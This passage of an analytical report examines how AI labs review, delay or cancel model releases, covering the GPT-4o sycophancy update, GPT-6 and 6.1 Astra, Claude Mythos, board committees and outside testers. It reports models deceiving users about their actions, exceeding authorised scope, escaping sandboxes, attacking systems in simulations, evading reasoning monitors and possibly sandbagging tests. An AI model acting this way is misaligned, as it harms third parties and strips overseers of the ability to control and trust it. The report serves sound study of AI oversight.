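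OpenAI also narrowed what it reviewed that month. It released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Security researchers later raised concerns about the model, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI pointed to its framework, which covers only releases with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. The new framework also dropped persuasion, the risk that had given GPT-4o its medium rating. OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 could not help anyone build a weapon, but within two weeks it discovered that a model far below every threshold can still harm many people.

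### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them were asking for advice about their health or relationships.

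A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the review in unusual detail. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each one, staff developed several small changes to the training, tested them separately, and then combined them. For this update, the changes covered user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

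During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals". The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and this change was probably especially important. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

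Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update in areas such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the danger for a while and company researchers were studying related problems.

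Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

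OpenAI then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because the signals from users were positive. It later called this "the wrong call". It didn't say who made the decision.

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was in use for about five days, but all users had it for only about three days before the withdrawal began.

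The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the vibe checks. The details of the A/B test support this view. OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings it had trained the update on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the test, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was good for its users.

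Suppose one update in ten has a hidden tendency to flatter, and testers say that something feels off with half of the flattering updates and a tenth of the others. If they say this about an update, the chance that it is flattering rises from 10% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 36%. Suppose also that users approve of 90% of flattering updates and 70% of the others. If they approve of this one, the chance rises to about 42%. These figures are invented, but they show how user approval can be a reason for more concern if staff suspect that users like the model because it flatters them.

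In OpenAI's defence, nobody knew beforehand that the fault was flattery. Testers probably find something slightly odd in many updates, and a company that withheld them all would rarely improve anything. But staff could have spent a few days measuring what the testers had noticed, for instance by giving the old and new versions 200 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan. If the old version praised 20% of the plans and the new one 40%, the difference would be more than four times what chance usually produces. The update replaced a model that already worked, so a week's delay would have done very little harm.

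The episode is the clearest case of a company discounting a warning before a release, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, so it doesn't show that a launch date was the reason. The pressure seems to have come from a routine in which updates went out regularly and good numbers were normally enough to approve them.

### What OpenAI changed in its launch rules

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before every launch. False statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems would now count as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. This last change is the most important because it gives some formal weight to objections that nobody can yet quantify.

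The company also began to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to let volunteers try some models early and report problems directly. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later concluded that no launch is really small, and promised to announce even minor updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, or who decides when a product manager thinks their objection is trivial. A rule that lets testers' impressions block a launch may achieve little if the person who wants the launch also decides which impressions count. There are some signs that the company took the change seriously. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had to pass an alignment evaluation that could block even its internal use, and OpenAI has shelved a finished model over its behaviour.

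### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests in 2024 to avoid rushed work, but time was short again before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The system card says that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not think this was a significant danger with Opus 4.6, because staff could see a great deal of the model's behaviour and gave it little control over important decisions.

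A model could distort a result without bad intentions. Suppose it attempts a dangerous task 100 times. It succeeds 30 times and fails 30 times, and the testing software crashes in the other 40 attempts. If staff discard the crashed attempts, the success rate is 50%. If the model repairs the software so that a crash counts as a failure, the rate drops to 30%. Both rules might look sensible to a tired engineer the night before a deadline, but the model would exceed a 40% threshold only under the first.

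Anthropic has not reported that anything like this happened, and engineers now commonly use AI to write and repair code. Without the model's help, staff might have left more bugs in the tests. The company could easily reduce the risk by having a different model check each repair and by rerunning the repaired tests on an older model whose scores it already knows. It deserves credit for disclosing the practice, which outsiders had no other way to discover.

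### David Robinson's resignation, autumn 2026

OpenAI's release cycle has grown shorter since the reports of 2025. When the company merged safety and research in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles "have come down greatly", according to a memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Chen added that the demands on safety kept increasing. The merger was supposed to give safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions, which might help them raise problems before anyone sets a date.

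On 3 October, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he believes is needed. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working and did not blame them.

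Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

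OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That same week, it had shelved a planned launch after the model did badly in its safety tests, which is good evidence that a release date doesn't always override a review.

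The flattery episode shows the strength and limits of iterative deployment. Users quickly revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could replace the model within days. But it could not have taken back a method for making a weapon once someone had copied it, and a model that breaks into another company's computers during testing can do harm before it is released. Robinson's comparison is therefore strongest for rare dangers that a company can't undo. It is weaker for everyday faults, which staff partly learn about from ordinary use. The comparison is also limited because nuclear engineers have had decades to study reactors, which change far more slowly than AI models.

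### How much weight these accounts can bear

Most of the evidence comes from insiders, many of them anonymous. People who thought a review went well have little reason to call a reporter, so the public hears more from those who were unhappy. Most of the OpenAI red-teamers Sherwood News interviewed in 2024 thought that the company took safety seriously and that the process was robust. But outside red-teamers see only part of a review and are seldom present for the launch decision. Employees may know more but be less free to talk. OpenAI, for example, once asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Even employees can find it hard to judge a review. One former employee told Obsolete that safety work was so divided up that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

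Admissions by the companies are more convincing because the companies had reasons to stay silent. These include OpenAI's account of the flattering update, its representative's comments on the GPT-4o schedule, and Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6. They establish that time pressure affected testing at two leading companies, and that OpenAI once released an update despite its own testers' doubts. They don't establish that anyone knowingly released a model that failed a test for catastrophic risk.

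No public evidence links a shortened review to a catastrophe, but that doesn't show the process is safe, because a dangerous process could have been lucky so far. If each of ten hurried releases had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all ten without one would be about 90%.

The number of days is also a poor measure of a review, since a company with good automated tests may learn more in a week than another learns in three months. It would be more useful to know when staff stopped changing the model, which tests they ran on the final version, and which requested tests they did not run. If no requested tests were left out, a short review would be much easier to defend. A company could publish all three in its system card without helping attackers.

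## Cases where a review delayed or narrowed a release

OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week David Robinson resigned. This is the clearest public case of a new model failing a safety review. Earlier reviews had ended in compromises, which help show what else OpenAI could have done.

### Claude Opus 4 and the worse answer

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its testers could not determine whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy then in force, a model with that ability needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Staff had ruled out the ability in every earlier model.

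Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. These included software that screens conversations as they happen and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need them because staff could still rule out the danger that the safeguards were meant to address.

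This way of ending a review makes sense when safeguards are cheap compared with the harm. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $20 million in computing power and wrongly refused requests, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost $10 billion, the threshold D/(D + L) is about 0.2%. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is higher than that. Testers can seldom show that the chance is lower, so more months of testing would probably not change the decision.

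The method works only if a company already has safeguards that would be strong enough if the worse answer were true. Anthropic had spent months preparing its safeguards. OpenAI was less ready when it faced a similar doubt about Astra, because its framework did not yet specify safeguards for the Critical threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview and limited access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company feared what other people might do with the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). Limiting access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

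The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says the group had a dozen founding partners, about 40 more organisations soon afterwards, and 150 in more than 15 countries by June. It also says some users of the chat service Discord reached the model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access.

Each new partner can help fix more software, but it can also leak access. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in. With 12 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. It rises to about 41% with 52 organisations and 78% with 150. A decision to limit access therefore needs a new review when the company adds many users, even if the model stays the same.

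Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, called that release "deliberately more conservative". The company still divides its top model this way, into Fable and Mythos.

### Astra in August and September 2026

While OpenAI was still developing Astra, tests over a few days in early August showed large gains in the model's hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical threshold. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had also begun monitoring Astra whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and testing.

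Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay. OpenAI never suggested that it might abandon the model. Three days after that article, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release Astra.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its training systems. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and continued with smaller runs in the meantime. OpenAI described the costs and delays to its research as "great". Monitoring alone required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used.

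On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored perfectly on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

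In the same post, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first to fix their own weaknesses. Initially, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI had not announced a release date before August, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned the model came out.

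OpenAI also disclosed doubts that it had not resolved. It reported in the system card that models like Astra could evade the software that monitors their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. In a passage quoted by Transformer, an AI newsletter, OpenAI conceded that if the model secretly did badly on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions one of the company's main pieces of evidence, the test in which Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, because the model may have recognised that it was a test.

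More direct evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. On 28 September, it reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, the model had created fake identities to deceive software developers and added malicious code to public projects. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results may be accurate, but OpenAI's tests had clearly not covered all the behaviour that mattered.

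### The rule about halting development

OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules and let the rest continue. It never announced a complete halt to Astra's development, although its framework requires one until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model.

The company has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but it had not yet found that it had. It also began listing stricter controls that day. By the time it confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, it had described the protections it thought such a model needed against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. If those descriptions count as specifying the safeguards, the duty to halt ended as soon as it clearly applied.

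The timing weakens this defence. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had spent the previous weeks defining the new security requirements and starting to implement them, and some Astra training was running at the time. If OpenAI had assumed the worse answer on 7 August, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, the rule would have required it to stop all development of Astra until the requirements were complete. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to "slow down" until it had the right safeguards, which is weaker than requiring a halt.

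OpenAI also described the new safeguards in blog posts while it was still rewriting the framework. The posts cover isolation, monitoring and refusals in some detail, but they don't state what test result would have blocked release. OpenAI met much of the rule's purpose by restricting risky work and adding protections, but it did not show that it had met the rule's literal terms.

OpenAI also did not name who made that judgement. Its September post states the conclusion as something "we believe". Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) normally advises on such judgements, but there is no public record of what it recommended about Astra.

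### GPT-6.1 Astra

By late September, OpenAI had a new model ready, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The company planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan. The article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems.

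Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, since it did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

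Exceeding its authority is a worse fault in a model that also misreports what it did. Suppose a shop owner asks the model to prepare a refund for her approval, and it sends the money at once. She can call the bank if the model reports the payment accurately, but if it reports that the refund is waiting for her approval, she may not learn of the mistake until the customer has spent the money.

In a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain linked the problem to the model's increased persistence, a trait that users want. She said OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The unreleased model that spent an hour escaping its sandbox to post a contest entry was also persistent. Persistence would raise both models' scores on a test that counts completed tasks.

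Jain announced the decision and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the news reports do not name the person or body that made the decision. The chief executive, Sam Altman, can delegate the final choice, so Jain may have made it, or may have recommended it and then explained it to the press. If Jain could stop the release alone, the head of safety has something close to a veto over future launches, whereas Altman's agreement with one recommendation would not show that he would accept the next.

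The reports also differ on what OpenAI decided. The Journal described the release as scrapped, while Beaumont called it a delay. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, pointed out that the company could still launch the model later. OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, so it kept most of the work behind the product it cancelled.

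Outside experts mostly approved of the halt. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also warned that agents working in groups can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, so the fault might have been worse once the model was in use. But the company had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

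Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how the company had reached it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it a small step and thought clear regulation would do more than talk of slowing down. Jackson (2026) made this criticism more sharply in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, arguing that OpenAI had probably chosen correctly but that no private company should have been making the choice.

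The decision leaves the standard unclear. Jain compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale and had its own record of unauthorised attacks in the British tests. If "the bar" means doing no worse than the last model, the rule prevents a decline, but a new model with the same faults at the same rate would still pass. A fixed limit on false reports and unauthorised actions would avoid that, provided the company set it before seeing the results.

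### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. If the company followed its stated plan, the two models share a base model and differ mainly in their later training, when developers teach a model how to behave. OpenAI also wrote in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The release means someone at OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 good enough. The faults may have become rarer, but a company can also reach that judgement by changing the tests or accepting more risk. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

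Comparing the two models on old and new tests would help settle this. Suppose GPT-6.1 misreported its actions in 6% of the original tests and GPT-6.2 did so in 2%. If the rates were 6% and 5% on new tests written after OpenAI finished training GPT-6.2, most of the apparent improvement would not carry over to new situations. If they were 6% and 2%, the case for the release would be much stronger. OpenAI could publish this comparison without helping attackers.

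### The choices between yes and no

A company can combine several measures short of withholding a model entirely. OpenAI delayed Astra, added tests, strengthened safeguards and limited access, all within a single month.

| Outcome | Example | What it costs | What risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Lost sales, and users wait for the benefits | All of it, unless staff use the time to change something |
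| More testing | Astra, August 2026 | Staff time, computing power and often a delay | Faults the tests can't detect |
| Stronger safeguards | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Computing power and wrongly refused requests | Attacks that get past the safeguards |
| Limited access | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fewer customers, and some defenders go without | Leaks, stolen accounts and misuse by approved users |
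| Internal use only | OpenAI's long-running model, before release | No sales, plus the cost of monitoring staff use | Sabotage, escape and theft, which outsiders may never hear about |
| Cancellation | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Lost sales and some wasted training | The copies that remain, and the same faults in a successor |

Delay is most valuable before a step that a company can't reverse. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years, which anyone would be able to download and run. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman's reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI used the time for more safety tests and released the model in August. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can still restrict access after launch, so a similar fault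 would justify a shorter delay.

Limited access and stronger safeguards tend to help more with dangers that come from users than with a model that acts without permission, because even a trustworthy hospital or bank can't stop the model from misreporting what it did. This may be why OpenAI did not simply offer GPT-6.1 to a small group of customers, though monitoring and requiring users to approve each important action would have reduced the risk.

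Internal use can continue after a company cancels a launch, and it is unclear from the reports about GPT-6.1 whether OpenAI's staff kept using it. If staff gave such a model 10,000 tasks a day and it misreported its actions in 2% of them, they would receive 200 false reports a day, some perhaps about safety experiments or changes to the company's code. The model would pose no direct risk to the public, but errors in that work could affect every later model.

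OpenAI evaluates a model's alignment before using it internally, which gives some protection against this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain's aim of keeping development safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also went further than shelving and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Switching a model off ends the danger from its actions, but someone could still steal or restart it unless the company also deletes the weights. However, researchers may need the model to find out why it misbehaved.

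When a lab cancels a launch, the sign-off should also record who may still use the model internally, for which tasks, and until when. Without that record, a model that failed its review could be used for more sensitive work inside the company than it would have been by customers.

### Whether these reviews have force

The GPT-6.1 case can support two views of AI companies. One is that safety staff found a serious problem and the company gave up a valuable launch because of it. The other is that companies stop a release when they lose little by stopping or benefit from it, and then cite the review as the reason.

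The timing supports the first view. OpenAI held its annual developer conference the day after the announcement and could have presented GPT-6.1 there. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe AI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted after the August pause that OpenAI was also preparing to go public. The fault was a form of deception, and after an earlier update flattered its users, OpenAI had listed deception as a reason to block a launch.

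A sceptic could argue that OpenAI didn't need the new model much. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, and the company claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's best model. OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. The lost work may also have been small. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a September post, estimated that GPT-6.1 could be trained largely within a week. The announcement was also conveniently timed, since OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission, it had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week, and the White House was about to question AI executives.

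Cancelling a release is better evidence of a strong review when the company loses more by doing it. Suppose a company with a strong review stops half of its failing models however much it loses, while an opportunistic company stops half when it would lose little but only 5% when it would lose a lot. An observer who starts at 50% on whether the review is strong should stay there after a cancellation with a small loss, because both kinds of company would cancel equally often. After one with a large loss, her confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. GPT-6.1 probably falls between these two cases, so it is moderate evidence that OpenAI's review is strong.

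The August slowdown is weaker evidence. OpenAI lost time and computing power, and the delay led to better protections. But the company always intended to release Astra, and it judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. Mythos Preview doesn't clearly support either view, because limiting access protected the public and also gave Anthropic's large partners early use of a powerful tool.

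Outsiders also see a biased sample, because companies have good reasons to announce that they held back a dangerous model and few reasons to announce that they released one despite a poor result. To tell which view is right, an observer would need a list of every model that failed an important test, with what the company did next and what it expected to lose by delaying. The sceptics would be right if models with similar faults got through whenever a competitor had just taken the lead, but the reviews would have real force if the company held such models back about as often then as at other times.

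Outsiders could learn more from even a single case if OpenAI disclosed the scores GPT-6.1 had to reach, when staff set them, what the SAG recommended, and whether any executive argued for release. If staff had set the required scores months earlier and an executive had argued for the October launch and lost, it would be hard to argue that the company stopped only because stopping suited it.

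## What boards, outside testers, staff and the law can stop

When a chief executive approves a release that safety staff oppose, the company's directors can overrule the decision. Outside testers and employees can only warn the directors, the authorities or the public. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release. All these groups depend heavily on what the company shows them and when.

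### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, has the strongest formal power to stop a launch. The board formed the committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when it became independent of management, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until their concerns are resolved.

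In October 2025 this power became part of an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated social purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation would control it. The attorneys general could have challenged the plan in court, but they agreed not to in return for certain terms. The committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, directors of the commercial company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

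The committee can therefore block a model that has passed the company's own review, but its members get most of their information from managers who may want to release the model. The members also have close ties to the business. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board.

No public record shows the committee halting a launch. The Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether it had ever done so, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may never have needed to halt one, or managers may fix problems before a briefing because they expect hard questions. Without a published count of the releases it has delayed or changed, outsiders can't tell whether the committee influences launches or simply approves them all.

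OpenAI's board has dismissed its chief executive once, on 17 November 2023, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The episode showed that directors can have full legal authority to make a decision and still be forced to reverse it. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and staff might well support it. But directors may hear of a launch only after it has happened. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter.

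### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mostly influences releases indirectly. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Except under the marginal-risk exception, the Trust receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved it.

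Anthropic gave the Trust three further powers on 29 April 2026. It can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, its approval is required for the choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. If the trustees doubt a safety argument, they can now get a second opinion even if management hasn't offered one. They can also ask for the review to stay private, which might make it easier to get frank answers about sensitive details but would keep the findings from the public.

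Requesting a review doesn't pause a release. Trustees who thought a launch was dangerous would have to persuade the board to stop it, and replacing directors would take too long to affect a launch planned for the following week. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's policy log records when the Trust received its new powers but not whether it has used them.

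### How much outside testers see before a launch

Outside testers usually work with a model in the last weeks before its release, under terms the company sets. OpenAI defined their role in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as confirming claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, or adding evidence to them. The company makes the claims and decides what to do if the evidence is weak.

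Outside testers may get very little time. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples. Given this awareness and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, though OpenAI could still truthfully report that an independent group had tested the model.

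Testers may also examine safeguards that the company then changes. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. OpenAI's account may be true, but the institute could not delay the launch until it had checked. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

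Companies can also restrict what testers publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with generous access, including the finished model, a version without its usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which helps readers judge the report, but readers can't tell what a less cooperative company would have removed.

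A tester can partly solve this by stating whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of following a launch schedule. Testers who work this way can find a problem while a company is still using a model only internally, but they can miss a model that arrives after the period ends.

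Outside testers' findings can change a company's conduct even when the testers cannot stop anything. In summer 2026, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that another METR study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

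### Anthropic's outside reviews and the calendar

Anthropic shows outside reviewers much more of its reasoning than a tester with a few days' access would see, but often too late to affect a decision. Suppose the CEO and the RSO approve a Risk Report on 1 March and send it to the board that day. The company plans a 3 March launch for a model the report covers. Reviewers may not receive the report until 8 March, and their comments aren't due until 7 April. By then, customers could have been using the model for five weeks.

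The reviewers would still be useful. Anthropic asks them whether its evidence supports its conclusions, where they disagree, and whether its redactions are reasonable. They may publish any concerns, including about how the company treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every few months, a criticism that comes too late for one model could improve the argument for the next. Anthropic also says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust see a report, and may require this later. The directors would then have the criticism when they read the report, but this would help with a launch only if the company also waited for the directors.

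Anthropic can split a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes sense for subjects as different as biology and computer security, but a reviewer who sees only the biology section can't judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check could reveal a missing signature, but it doesn't assess whether the people who signed made a good decision.

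### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot.

Each outside group has a different subject. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them, and whether anyone would notice. It has six people working on this for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, choosing its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception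 and similar faults. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the help but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

Transluce's terms with OpenAI show how an assessor's finding could reach someone with the power to act on it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a dispute about access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and may also approach the committee directly. OpenAI will give the committee the full, unredacted findings. The committee usually relies on managers, so this will give it at least one account of the alignment tests that managers didn't write.

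OpenAI decides how much Transluce's assessors see. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can refuse requests for more access. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes a refusal embarrassing for OpenAI. Transluce isn't taking payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

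The limits on publication are tighter. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that are only in internal use. If Transluce found that an unreleased model routinely lied to staff, it could tell the committee but not the public. Apollo also agreed, in terms quoted by Mowshowitz, to publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when the company declines to confirm something.

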